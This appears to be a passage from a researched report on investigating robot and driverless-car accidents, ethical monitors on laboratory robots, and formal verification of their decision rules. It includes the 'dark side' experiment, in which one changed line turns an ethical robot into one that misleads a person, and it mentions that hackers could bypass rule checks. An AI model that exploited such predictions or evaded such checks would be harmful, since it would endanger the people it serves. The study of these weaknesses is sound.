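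The data also contained evidence against him. The car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned it. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He was one warning away from another strikeout when he crashed. Tesla had these records too, so like Uber it had evidence of inattention well before anyone died, but it neither gave him extra training nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

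Two questions remained in dispute. One was whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency braking. This depends on how Tesla designed the software, so a recording of a single trip may not settle it. The other was whether Autopilot had caused McGee's inattention. He believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car, but the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have been distracted without it, and no recorder can show what he would have done in a car without Autopilot.

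In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, and that Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025), and many similar cases had been dismissed or settled before trial. When that happens, the public may never learn what the data contained.

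Tesla has appealed the verdict. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the appeals court to overturn it, arguing that it expands product liability by imposing a duty to fit non-standard features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned or, failing that, the punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending, so the division of fault could still change.

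In a more recent case, the pedal record counted against the driver. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. That is strong evidence about who controlled the car's speed, but it need not settle who was at fault. In the Florida case, McGee was also pressing the accelerator, and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible.

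### Reasons and results

Investigators could trace the software's mistake unusually well in the Tempe data, from where it began to how it spread, because Uber had divided the driving into stages. One stage labelled each object, another predicted its path and a third planned the car's movements. But investigators also needed to know how Uber had designed the system, because the log showed the label changing but not that each change erased the woman's tracking history, or that the one second without braking was deliberate. They also couldn't tell from the data why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

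Cruise's data also recorded some of the reasons for the taxi's actions. The "side impact" label shows why the taxi pulled over. Before the Nissan hit her, the woman had walked across the taxi's lane, and the taxi had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in it. Another entry shows that it did so because a learned model had predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman argues that accelerating towards her was still inconsistent with California's rule that drivers must slow down for people on crossings. An investigator can read the prediction in the log and compare the action with the law, even though the log does not show how the model reached it.

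Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, identified no hardware or software failure. That finding means the taxi dragged a woman along the road while its parts were working as designed, which shifts the inquiry from a faulty component to the people who decided what the car should do after a collision. Outsiders can't check all of the analysis because Cruise redacted confidential business information from the published version. The missing details include the direction in which the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her.

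The Tesla data explained least at the most important moment, when Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision. The car displayed a visual alert, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida notes that the car reported no cause. The draft standard for social robots would allow the same omission, and this case is a good argument for requiring the software to record the reason whenever it has one.

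### Factories and care homes

Accidents with factory and care robots rarely produce public records this detailed, and even the deaths are hard to count. The US government institute that reported 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 found them by searching a federal file of workplace deaths for keywords. Larry Layne, a researcher at the institute, later searched the same file for 1992 to 2017 and counted 41. The second period includes all of the first, so the searches must have differed in what they counted as a robot-related death.

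Injury figures are no more reliable. Sanders, Şener and Chen found 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that American employers filed between 2015 and 2022. Most involved stationary robots, and the most common injuries included amputated fingers. Employers write these descriptions themselves, usually in a few sentences, so a reader may learn that a robot arm struck a worker but not whether the arm had received a command to stop.

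Neither count includes the hours people spent working near robots, so neither can give an accident rate. Companies that test vehicles on public roads keep better totals. Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before one first injured a pedestrian.

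Workplace statistics would not include Rose, whose care robot failed to call for help, because she was at home and not working. If she sued, she would have to ask a company for a file that only the company could search for, much as the Tesla plaintiffs did in 2023. Her robot would probably still be in her flat, which would help, unless someone had sent it back to the manufacturer for repair.

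## Laboratory robots that predict outcomes and choose by written rules

The recordings from Tempe, San Francisco and Key Largo became useful only after people had died or been severely injured, whereas an ethical monitor works before the robot acts. Researchers have run a few such monitors on real robots, all in laboratories. Between 2014 and 2019, the reasons for the robots' choices became much easier to read, but the monitors considered fewer actions and did so less often.

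### Arkin's veto

Ronald Arkin's governor for armed robots can only block or adjust an attack that the robot's own software has proposed. His team demonstrated it on a simulated drone whose software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where its orders allow attacks. One of the governor's stored prohibitions is

`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

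which means that the drone has identified a target and that the target is close to a cultural landmark. The team counted the cemetery as a landmark, so both halves are true and the governor blocks the attack.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi, and the drone's orders require it to attack convoys. The governor rejects every bomb release position that would damage the hospital or the flats, and chooses one that spares both but could kill the people in the taxi. It permits this because a table sets how much collateral damage is acceptable for a target of a given importance. The prohibitions are easy to read and argue about, but the risk to the people in the taxi depended on a figure that Arkin's team made up, like the rest of the table, for the demonstration.

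Arkin said in a Robohub interview that he believed the same framework could govern service robots, and that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care. A care robot needs more than a veto on its actions because it can also fail someone by doing nothing, as Rose's robot did.

### The robot and the hole

In 2014, Winfield, Blum and Liu, in *Towards an ethical robot*, described a monitor that predicts harm by simulation. Their consequence engine simulates each action open to the robot, together with the likely movements of anyone nearby, and scores the result for both. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a hole. Suppose a woman is walking towards a hole that she has not noticed, and a robot near her has four possible moves:

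| Robot's move | Score for robot | Score for woman | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | she falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | they collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | she falls in |

If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the lowest score for her, which here is "ahead right". The robot deliberately moves into her path because a bump would harm her less than a fall. If a real robot did this, an investigator would need the scores to tell whether it was attempting a rescue or had a navigation fault.

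The team tested the idea on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. A second e-puck played the human. It could avoid obstacles but had no information about the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The engine ran on a laptop because the simulator needed more computing power than the robot had, and a tracking system supplied both robots' positions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second per decision was enough to simulate about 30 possible actions for ten seconds each.

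Winfield stresses in an article on Robohub that the engine only determines what the robot should not do. It could still produce a rescue because the 30 actions were moves to points on a grid, some of those points lay in the second robot's path, and the engine rated all the other moves lower. Bremner and colleagues doubt that this would work in most other settings, where nobody could divide the space into so few possible moves.

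In every trial, the robot avoided the hole when it was alone in the arena and intercepted the "human", a second e-puck, when one was heading for the hole. The rescues depended on the second e-puck's sensors, which made it turn away from obstacles, as a person looking at her phone might not.

### Two people in danger

The team then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once, from the same distance. The robot saved at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58%), including 3 runs (9%) in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14.

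In the run that Winfield and colleagues show in detail, the engine ranked neither rescue above the other. The robot steered for both "humans" at once, missed both, and carried on to its goal, which it reached in 21.2 seconds, compared with 14.8 seconds in a run with only one "human" to save. Successes in other runs were largely luck. Because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, the engine sometimes detected danger to one "human" first and sent the robot that way.

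A rule telling the robot to pick one at random and stick with the choice would probably have saved more of them. The 58% is therefore partly due to the written rules, which did not cover two people in equal danger. A lawyer would look for such a gap after an accident, and anyone could have found it by reading the rules beforehand.

The code that ran on the robot also differed from the two-branch rule. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* explains that the robot scored each action with a weighted sum based on its distance from the goal, the danger to itself, the danger to the "humans" and its distance from them, then took the action with the highest score. The team chose weights that put human safety first, so the robot's choices could match the written rule, but a reader has to work through the weights to check that they do.

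Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, recalled that the team had set out to test a consequence engine and "ended up building a minimally ethical robot". He did not claim that an ethicist would call it ethical. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other group, led by Michael and Susan Anderson, that had given real robots moral principles.

### The ethical layer of 2019

Bremner and colleagues dropped the weighted sum because a single number makes a decision hard to follow and hard to prove anything about. Their ethical layer has four modules, for simulation, planning, decision and logging. A decision goes through these steps:

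1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes tasks, each of which is a place to walk to. The simulation module predicts the paths that the robot and the human will take, and measures how close each will get to danger.
2. The decision module checks the measurements. If every proposed task leaves the human too close to danger, it calls the planning module.
3. The planning module suggests three places where the robot could cut across the human's path: the earliest one it can reach in time, and two further along. The simulation module tests these too.
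4. The decision module compares the tasks two at a time and sends the best one to the controller.
5. The logging module, which is a small ethical black box, stores what the other modules did.

The simulation is very simple. It assumes that the human walks in a straight line towards an object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops within half a metre of the robot.

Bremner and colleagues used the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction as the written principles. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. It must obey human orders unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two. The team chose these laws because they are simple and well known, but does not recommend them as a real code.

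The decision module applies the laws by turning each one into a distance. It first compares two tasks by how far they leave the human from danger. If they tie, it compares how close they bring the robot to the place it was ordered to go and, if they tie again, how far they leave the robot from danger. Two optional rules settle any remaining tie. If the human is still far from danger, the robot prefers the interception point where it will wait longer, which allows for errors in its predictions. If the human is close to danger, it prefers a shorter walk, because a walking robot may fall over.

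The robot treats tasks as equally safe for the human if they all keep the human beyond a threshold distance from danger. If the threshold is 1.5 metres, distances of 1.6 and 3 metres count as equal, and the robot's orders decide between the tasks. If the distances are 1.4 and 1.2 metres, the robot chooses the first task, whatever its orders and however dangerous the task is for the robot. The robot's ethics therefore depend partly on the threshold, which an inspector who read only the three laws would miss. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and note that a higher threshold for the robot's own danger could make it more inclined to protect itself.

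### Five demonstrations and their logs

The team tested the layer with two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One ran the ethical layer and the other played the human. Two objects stood at the far side, and the team designated one of them as dangerous.

| Demonstration | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Its own goal is the dangerous object, and the "human" stands still | Went to the safe object instead |
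| Obedience | The same, but the "human" has ordered it to the dangerous object | Went to the dangerous object |
| Rescue | The "human" walks towards the dangerous object | Intercepted it, then went to its own goal |
| Rescue against orders | The same, but the "human" has ordered the robot to the dangerous object | Intercepted it, then obeyed |
| Rescue with extra rules | As in the plain rescue, with the two optional rules switched on | Waited in the path of the "human", nearer the danger |

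In the rescue against orders, the robot delayed the order, then carried it out. The log shows that, of five possible tasks, three left the "human" too close to the dangerous object. The other two took the robot too far from where it had been ordered to go, but the module compares human safety first, so the order did not affect that choice. Someone who asked "Why did you ignore me?" could get an accurate answer from this log.

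Besides beliefs and rules, the log stores the result of each comparison, the positions of both robots and the score of each alternative. These entries record the steps that produced the choice, which makes fault easier to attribute than with a learned controller, whose written reasoning may not reflect how it chose.

The rescue with extra rules shows how useful that detail can be. The team had also cut the danger threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 metre so that the new rules would work in a small arena. Someone who only watched the trial couldn't have told whether the new rules or the lower threshold made the robot wait nearer the danger. The log shows that two interception points were safe enough for both robots and that the robot took the one with the longer wait.

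Bremner and colleagues also proved by model checking that the decision module follows the three laws, given its beliefs. Neither the proof nor the log shows whether those beliefs were true, so an investigator needs other evidence to establish whether a "human" the robot believed to be safe really was.

### What the monitor could not do

The 2019 layer made about one decision a second and compared at most five tasks, whereas the 2014 engine made two decisions a second and compared about 30 actions. The team settled on the slower rate by trial, because it let the robot react fast enough without overloading the NAO's controller with requests. They also limited the planning module to three suggestions to keep the robot responsive.

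One decision a second was enough because the "human" and the robot moved so slowly, at about 0.02 and 0.04 metres a second. The "human" would take 75 seconds to cross the last 1.5 metres before the dangerous object, enough time for the monitor to make about 75 decisions. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second would cross that distance in just over one second, which leaves time for one decision at most. The robot was also twice as fast as the "human" it had to save, an advantage few care robots will have.

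Even at this pace, the predictions were imprecise. In the plain rescue, errors in the simulated walking times made the robot arrive from the side instead of meeting the "human" head-on. The rescue still worked because the robot kept replanning. The robot would have hardly any time to replan if a person were walking at normal speed.

Four external cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second, and the software already contained a list of dangerous objects, so the robot did not have to find the person or the danger itself. In Rose's flat, the monitor would have had neither source of information.

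The planning module also relied on a rule of thumb that the team wrote for this one scenario. Bremner and colleagues say it doesn't generalise well and probably misses the best plans even here. They suggest using machine learning to search for good plans, but that would need a single overall score, the kind they had removed to make decisions readable. A sensible compromise would be to use a score to find candidate plans and the explicit rules to choose among them, but the score would still determine which plans the rules were applied to.

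The published results consist of one trial per demonstration, which the team describes as representative of several. They include no success rate, so readers cannot tell whether the robot always succeeds or fails one time in ten. The team also did not repeat the test with two people in danger, although it notes that Asimov's laws cannot resolve that conflict.

### One changed line

An ethical robot is easy to turn into a harmful one. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed this with a game for two NAOs. One played a human who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other knew the answer and could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button. About once a second, its ethical layer predicted where both robots would end up after each option, and gave each of them a desirability score

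q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. At the wrong button q is about 0.08, and a metre away it is almost 1. The layer then imposed the option with the highest total score, provided that the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2. One line of code defined the total:

| Robot | Total score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the human's score | Points to the correct button if the human heads for the wrong one |
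| Competitive | its own score | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | minus the human's score | Points to the wrong button if the human heads for the correct one |

Vanderelst and Winfield argued that this danger is built into the approach. A robot can protect people only if it can predict what they will do and what will hurt them, and the same predictions help it exploit them. They considered making each robot confirm its rules with a secure server before it operated, but thought that determined designers or hackers would bypass this check. They concluded that engineering could not prevent misuse and that legislation was necessary.

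Engineering alone won't stop a malicious manufacturer, but the experiment shows one way to make an investigation easier. When a single line of code decides whose interests count, which is not the case in a robot trained from examples, an inspector knows where to look, and a log of installed software versions can show whether anyone changed that line.

The change could also happen by accident. In the 2019 paper by Bremner and colleagues, the printed definition of how the robot compares two tasks has its inequality signs reversed. Read literally, it would make the robot choose the task that leaves the human closer to danger. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear, and the robots behaved correctly, so the error is only in the printed definition. The same error in the robot's code would have produced something close to the aggressive robot.

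### Is it morality or just safety?

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that nobody has given a good reason to build robots that reason morally, and that commercial development should stop until someone does. Lifts and lawnmowers can hurt people too, and engineers made them safer with door sensors and blade guards. If a robot is too complex to predict, its owner can restrict where it works. They also object to the word "moral", which may lead people to believe that the robot cares about them.

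They add that a system can be in a situation with moral stakes without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, an AI system that analyzes emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and passes its findings to the operator, who makes the decision.

This criticism fits the 2014 robot well, since keeping someone out of a hole is ordinary safety engineering, but it fits the rescue against orders less well. If Rose's robot had run the 2019 rules and predicted that she would fall from her chair, it would have had to get in her way, even if she told it to move. Rose is an adult, and she may think reaching the top cupboard is worth the risk. Unlike fitting a blade guard, putting her safety above her wishes is a moral choice, and a legally doubtful one, whether or not anyone calls the robot moral.

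*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight researchers and commentators, who often disagree. Byford argues that machines such as driverless cars must sometimes act before a human could make a considered decision. This answers the Corti example well, but only for emergencies. Poulsen wants care robots to adapt to each patient's values, but only within limits that designers set in advance. The Andersons would keep humans involved where people disagree about the ethics, and would blame a machine's misconduct on its designers and builders.

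In his reply, Winfield treats these robots as a scientific experiment on whether a computer can model moral behaviour, and he remains sceptical about using them in the real world. A ban on selling them would therefore do little harm to his research. His scepticism is also a reason not to cite his experiments as evidence that such robots are ready for people's homes.

### Whose principles?

Someone has to choose a monitor's written rules, and so far engineering convenience has partly determined that choice. Winfield explains in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to work out how to build a robot that follows an ethics of duty or virtue.

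Charisi and colleagues describe two alternatives. In one, the robot has a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and chooses the action that violates them least. The other, the Andersons' method, learns a principle from example dilemmas. Each example contains two actions, their ratings for features such as harm, benefit and respect for the person's autonomy, and a label showing which action is more ethical.

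When a robot learns from examples, someone must still judge the examples. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" that also depends on human judgment, because it compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. A robot could pass with one ethicist and fail with another. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) compares Asimov's laws with the Hippocratic Oath and with codes that Google's Gemini model wrote or amended. This comparison can show which code best matches a set of chosen answers, but it can't settle who should choose those answers.

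Two legal scholars would start from the law instead. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, predicts that profit-seeking companies will care more about their possible liability than about right and wrong. He borrows the idea of the "bad man", a person who ignores ethical rules, from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. The prediction is plausible, but it assumes that the company will be held liable. A company that expects nobody can prove what its robot did has little to fear, so the incentive Casey describes depends on recorders and on rules that make companies hand over the data.

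Pagallo, in *Even Angels Need the Rules*, argues that even morally perfect robots would need laws, and that no moral theory can supply them. A robot that judged only by outcomes would fit badly with laws that depend on intention, including much of criminal law. A robot with perfect intentions would not protect its owner from strict liability, under which the owner must pay even when not at fault. For example, if the 2014 robot bruised a woman while stopping her from falling into a hole, its good reasons might not determine who pays for the bruise.

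The monitor's design is compatible with this view. Winfield notes in a Robohub article that the engine could count an action as bad because it is unsafe, unethical or "not allowed" under a standard such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. Replacing Asimov's laws with legal ones seems the best course for a robot on sale, because legislators have at least some authority to choose for everyone. This won't be easy, because the 2019 layer can only use rules that reduce to numbers it can compare, such as distances, and "take reasonable care" does not. The law also doesn't cover many choices, including which of two strangers to save first.

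Pagallo also proposes special zones with relaxed legal rules, where people could test unpredictable robots in open surroundings. Such tests would be a useful next step for ethical monitors, since the 2014 and 2019 robots were tested only in a small arena.

### Robot experiments since 2025

Recent work has added new kinds of monitor, but little evidence from robots in physical danger or near people who are. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, replaced the written rules with a small language model that reads a description of the robot arm's task and estimates the probability p that it is unacceptable. The governor computes a risk score

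R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

where U measures the model's uncertainty and V how far apart its two probabilities are. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position.

The model learned from a dataset of everyday moral judgements and was right about 73% of the time. It passed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable cases (33%) and flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). A conservative safety filter, which is how the researchers describe the governor, should miss fewer dangers than this, even if it raises more false alarms. The more elaborate score, R, doesn't help, because with only two categories it always rises when p rises, so the extra terms never change which of two tasks is rated riskier.

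This governor reads the task description but, unlike the 2014 engine, does not simulate the scene, so it gives "move the pan to the table" the same score whether or not a child is standing there. The team tested it on simulated tasks, not on a physical arm.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) identifies a different weakness in governors and consequence engines, which judge single actions or short plans. A care robot could postpone a medicine reminder by ten minutes several times and pass every check, even though Rose missed her dose. The paper proposes a running total of how far the robot has departed from acceptable behaviour, which people could audit as the robot works. This would be a valuable addition to a recorder if someone can say how much each small departure should count.

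Researchers have also begun to study how people respond to such robots. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), 17 students and researchers at Ghent University made decisions alongside robots that differed in their awareness of values. All 17 worked or studied in the building where the experiment took place, so their reactions are a poor guide to how care home residents would react.

For household robots, *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) recommends testing dangerous failures first in simulation, then on hardware with harmless substitutes and an independent means of stopping the robot. It says that if a person steps in, researchers should report a rescue and not credit the robot with preventing the accident. They should also avoid treating measurements such as force or displacement as direct evidence about injury. The 2014 and 2019 experiments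 already used a second robot as a harmless substitute for a person. They measured how close that robot came to a hole or an object, and using those distances to support a claim about human safety would require trials that nobody has yet run.

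## Mathematical proof that a robot's choices follow its rules

Bremner and colleagues demonstrated their ethical layer in five situations. Those demonstrations don't show what the robot would do in other situations, so the researchers also ran a model checker on the layer's decision module, which ranks the robot's options. They believe the result was the first formally verified ethical robot, though they limit this claim in a footnote to a simple laboratory scenario.

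In *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems* (2014), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues checked only the decision module because a model of the whole robot would have been far too large. They explain that engineers traditionally used hybrid automata, which combine continuous motion with yes-or-no decisions. These models scale poorly as the decisions become more complex. The alternative is to write the decision-maker as a separate belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent and prove properties of that agent alone, while engineers test the sensors and motors in the usual ways.

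### The ranking rule with numbers

Suppose a woman has ordered the robot to a spot near a dangerous object, and the robot can choose among three tasks. Its simulation predicts these distances, which are invented for the example:

| Task | Woman to danger | Robot to ordered place | Robot to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 m | 0.1 m | 1.3 m |
| B | 1.8 m | 0.4 m | 0.9 m |
| C | 2.6 m | 0.3 m | 1.1 m |

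In most of the trials, the thresholds were 1.5 metres for both kinds of danger and 0.5 metres for the ordered place. The module compares the tasks like this:

1. *Her safety.* Task A leaves her within 1.5 metres of the danger, so it loses to B and C. Those two tie because both keep her beyond the threshold, even though C leaves her 80 centimetres further away.
2. *Her order.* B and C both bring the robot within half a metre of the ordered place, so they tie again.
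3. *The robot's safety.* Both leave the robot within 1.5 metres of the danger, so the one that keeps it further away wins. The robot chooses C.

Task A was best for both her order and the robot's safety, but the robot had already ruled it out because it was worse for her safety. If C had stopped 0.7 metres from the ordered place, the robot would have chosen B at the second step, accepting more danger to itself in order to obey.

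A small error in the simulation can also change the result. If it had put the woman 1.6 metres from danger under task A, all three tasks would have tied on her safety and on her order, and A would have won on the third step. When a prediction is close to the threshold, an error of two centimetres would be enough to change the result. To allow for such errors, the team set the threshold half a metre beyond the distance at which it counted a robot as having met danger.

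### How the model checker covers every case

A model checker can't try every possible distance, because there are infinitely many. But the ranking rule only needs to know which of two tasks is better on each count, or whether they tie. Bremner and colleagues therefore left out the distances and gave the module every possible combination of comparison results. Their checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), is built for BDI agents and works as follows:

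1. A translator converts the module's rules from Python, the language that ran on the robot, into a form that AJPF can execute.
2. The agent starts to reason. When it needs information, AJPF supplies one possible answer, such as "the human is close to danger, task 1 is safer for her, and the tasks tie on her order".
3. The agent applies its rules and stores its choice as a belief.
4. AJPF tests each state that the agent reaches against the property.
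5. When the agent finishes, or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined, AJPF goes back to the last point where it supplied information and supplies a different answer.
6. The check ends when AJPF has tried every answer, or when it finds a state that breaks the property.

The team wrote one property for each of Asimov's three laws. The one for obedience, with the names shortened, is

□( (B(current(t₁)) ∧ P(t₂ ≺ro t₁)) → P(t₁ ≺hd t₂) )

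The box means "always", B means "the agent believes", and P means "the agent's calculations show". The symbol ≺ro means "is better at reaching the ordered place than", and ≺hd means "is better at keeping the human from danger than". The formula says that the robot may choose task 1 over a task 2 that would obey the order better only if task 1 is safer for the human.

The module passed all three checks, but the printed formula for the first law presumably contains a misprint. It requires that the chosen task is *not* safer for the human than the alternative, which is the opposite of the explanation beside it. A module that worked correctly would violate this formula whenever it chose the safest task.

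The printed formulas also refer to the robot's "current plan", while the module's rules store a "current task". If the files that AJPF checked had the same mismatch, the "if" part of each formula would never be true and every formula would pass, whatever the robot did. The team published its code, so an outsider can check for this mismatch. A safety certifier or an expert witness should ask for those files rather than rely on the paper.

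All three formulas begin "if the robot has chosen task 1", so even correct versions would hold for a module that never chose anything. The team therefore also checked that the robot eventually chooses some task. With three tasks, this check quickly failed. AJPF had supplied contradictory answers, such as task 1 beating task 2, task 2 beating task 3 and task 3 beating task 1. With those answers, the module could not find a best task and did not choose one.

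Real distances can't form such a circle. The team set AJPF to exclude inconsistent answers and gave informal proofs that this was justified. The property then passed after about three days.

### A reversed sign would have passed

The proof does not cover the code that compares distances with thresholds. AJPF supplied only the results the code might return, and the module used them without checking them.

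The inequality signs in the paper's printed definition are reversed. If the robot's code had contained the same error, it would have reported the more dangerous task as the safer one, and the module would have chosen that task. All three properties would still have passed verification, even though the robot would have walked past people in danger.

A few ordinary tests with known distances would have caught the error, which is a good reason to test the code as well as prove things about it. The proof shows that the module puts the three laws in the right order, but it can't show that 1.5 metres is a sensible threshold.

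### Why three options took three days

Bremner and colleagues ran the checks on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory:

| Options | Assumptions | States | Time for each law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | none | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | none | not known | abandoned after a week |
| Three | consistent comparisons | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

A third option made the check more than 5,000 times slower, even with the assumptions to help. The cause is that the module compares tasks in pairs. Two tasks make one pair, which has three possible results for each of the three laws and two for the final tie-break on walking distance or waiting time. The human is also either close to danger or not. That gives

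2 × (3³ × 2) = 108

combinations. Three tasks make three pairs, and the number of combinations rises to

2 × (3³ × 2)³ = 314,928

Five tasks make ten pairs and about 4 × 10¹⁷ combinations. The number of states differs from the number of combinations because the agent passes through several states before each choice and the assumptions rule out some combinations. But the number of states grows in the same way, so a faster computer would help little.

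The proof covers at most three tasks, which the team considers enough because the planning module adds three. In the rescue trials, however, the robot compared five tasks, those three and two from its ordinary controller.

A short argument by hand closes most of this gap. The module chooses a task only if it beats every other task. Suppose it chose task 1 although task 2 would obey the order better. Then task 1 can't have beaten task 2 on the order, or on the robot's safety or the final tie-break, which count only when the tasks tie on the order. So task 1 must have been safer for the human, which is what the property requires. The argument doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so it works for any number.

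The model checker is still worth running because the hand argument is about the written rule, while AJPF checked a translation of the robot's code. If a programmer had put the laws in the wrong order, the code would have failed AJPF's check even with only two tasks.

A module has to be small for engineers to check it this way. Each new input multiplies the number of cases, and a raw measurement such as a distance can make that number infinite. So the designers leave path prediction and object recognition to other parts of the robot, which pass the module a few simple facts. Most of a robot's mistakes are likely to arise in those other parts.

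Proving a robot's choices in advance doesn't slow it down, because the checking finishes before the robot starts work. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends writing the robot's high-level decisions in Gwendolen, a BDI language, so that AJPF can check the same program the robot will run, without a translation from Python. This design limits what the robot can do, since its decisions have to fit a few rules and a few yes-or-no facts.

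### The grid on which someone always fell

An earlier proof also included a model of the world around the robot. In 2015, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* took the experiment with a robot, two "humans" and a hole, and rebuilt it on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

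AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that no human ever fell, because it found cases where the hole lay between the robot and the second human, and the robot could not get past it in time.

A second tool, PRISM, calculated the probabilities. The first human never fell, and the second fell with probability 0.71875. That allows a direct comparison with the 33 runs on real robots:

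| Result | Real robots | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human saved | 58% | 100% |
| Both saved | 9% | 28% |

The grid made the robot's task much too easy, because the robot could cross it in a single step. The humans on the grid also moved at random, whereas in the real trials they headed steadily for the hole. Anyone who used the grid's figures to estimate safety would have expected the robot never to lose both people, but it often did.

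The robot's first move left it unable to help the second human. Nobody was in danger yet, so the robot always went to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which put the hole between it and the second human. Each choice was correct under the rules at the time. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* acknowledges that the engine judges one action at a time and can't predict when an action will leave it with only bad options.

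The paper proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that the human had fallen. This guarantee held partly by accident. When both humans moved towards the hole together, the robot could save only one, so the guarantee should have failed for the other. It still held because the robot never had a safe path to the second human in those cases. If the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares, the result would have been different.

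So the team removed the grid and checked the consequence engine alone. AJPF gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any mixture of four outcomes: the human or the robot falling into the hole, and the human or the robot colliding with something. In all 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations, the engine chose an action it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted that all four would.

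This narrower result is more useful because it doesn't depend on how people walk or how fast the robot moves. But it shows only that the engine chooses correctly given the simulator's predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a woman will stop at the edge, the engine will act on that prediction and she will fall. An investigator who has both the proof and a log of the robot's beliefs can then rule out the ranking rules and look at the simulator, the sensors or the people who chose the thresholds. Without the log, the proof would be little help in deciding who was at fault.

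### Watching the assumptions

Assumptions about people are riskier than the harmless facts about distances that made the three-task check possible. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, show this with a cruise control program for a simulated car. They wanted to prove that the car would always, sooner or later, either believe the road was safe or be braking.

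With no assumptions, the check took just over 12 minutes and covered 7,378 states. The team then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. These two assumptions cut the check to four and a half minutes and 2,947 states.

The original program ignored a driver who accelerated dangerously. The team then changed it so that the car would never override the driver. Without assumptions, the new program failed the check, because a driver who kept accelerating could stop the car from ever braking. It passed under the assumption that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. In the simulator, a driver who broke this assumption could crash the car.

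Real drivers sometimes break the assumptions a proof relies on. In Key Largo, George McGee was pressing the accelerator as his Tesla approached the junction where it killed Naibel Benavides Leon. A proof that assumed he would not press the accelerator would have been valid, but it would not have protected her.

Ferrando and colleagues deal with this by using the same written assumptions to limit the cases that AJPF explores and to generate a runtime monitor. This software watches the running system for events that break the assumptions. When the simulated driver accelerated dangerously, the monitor reported it at that moment. The monitor took about half a millisecond to process each event and hardly affected memory use.

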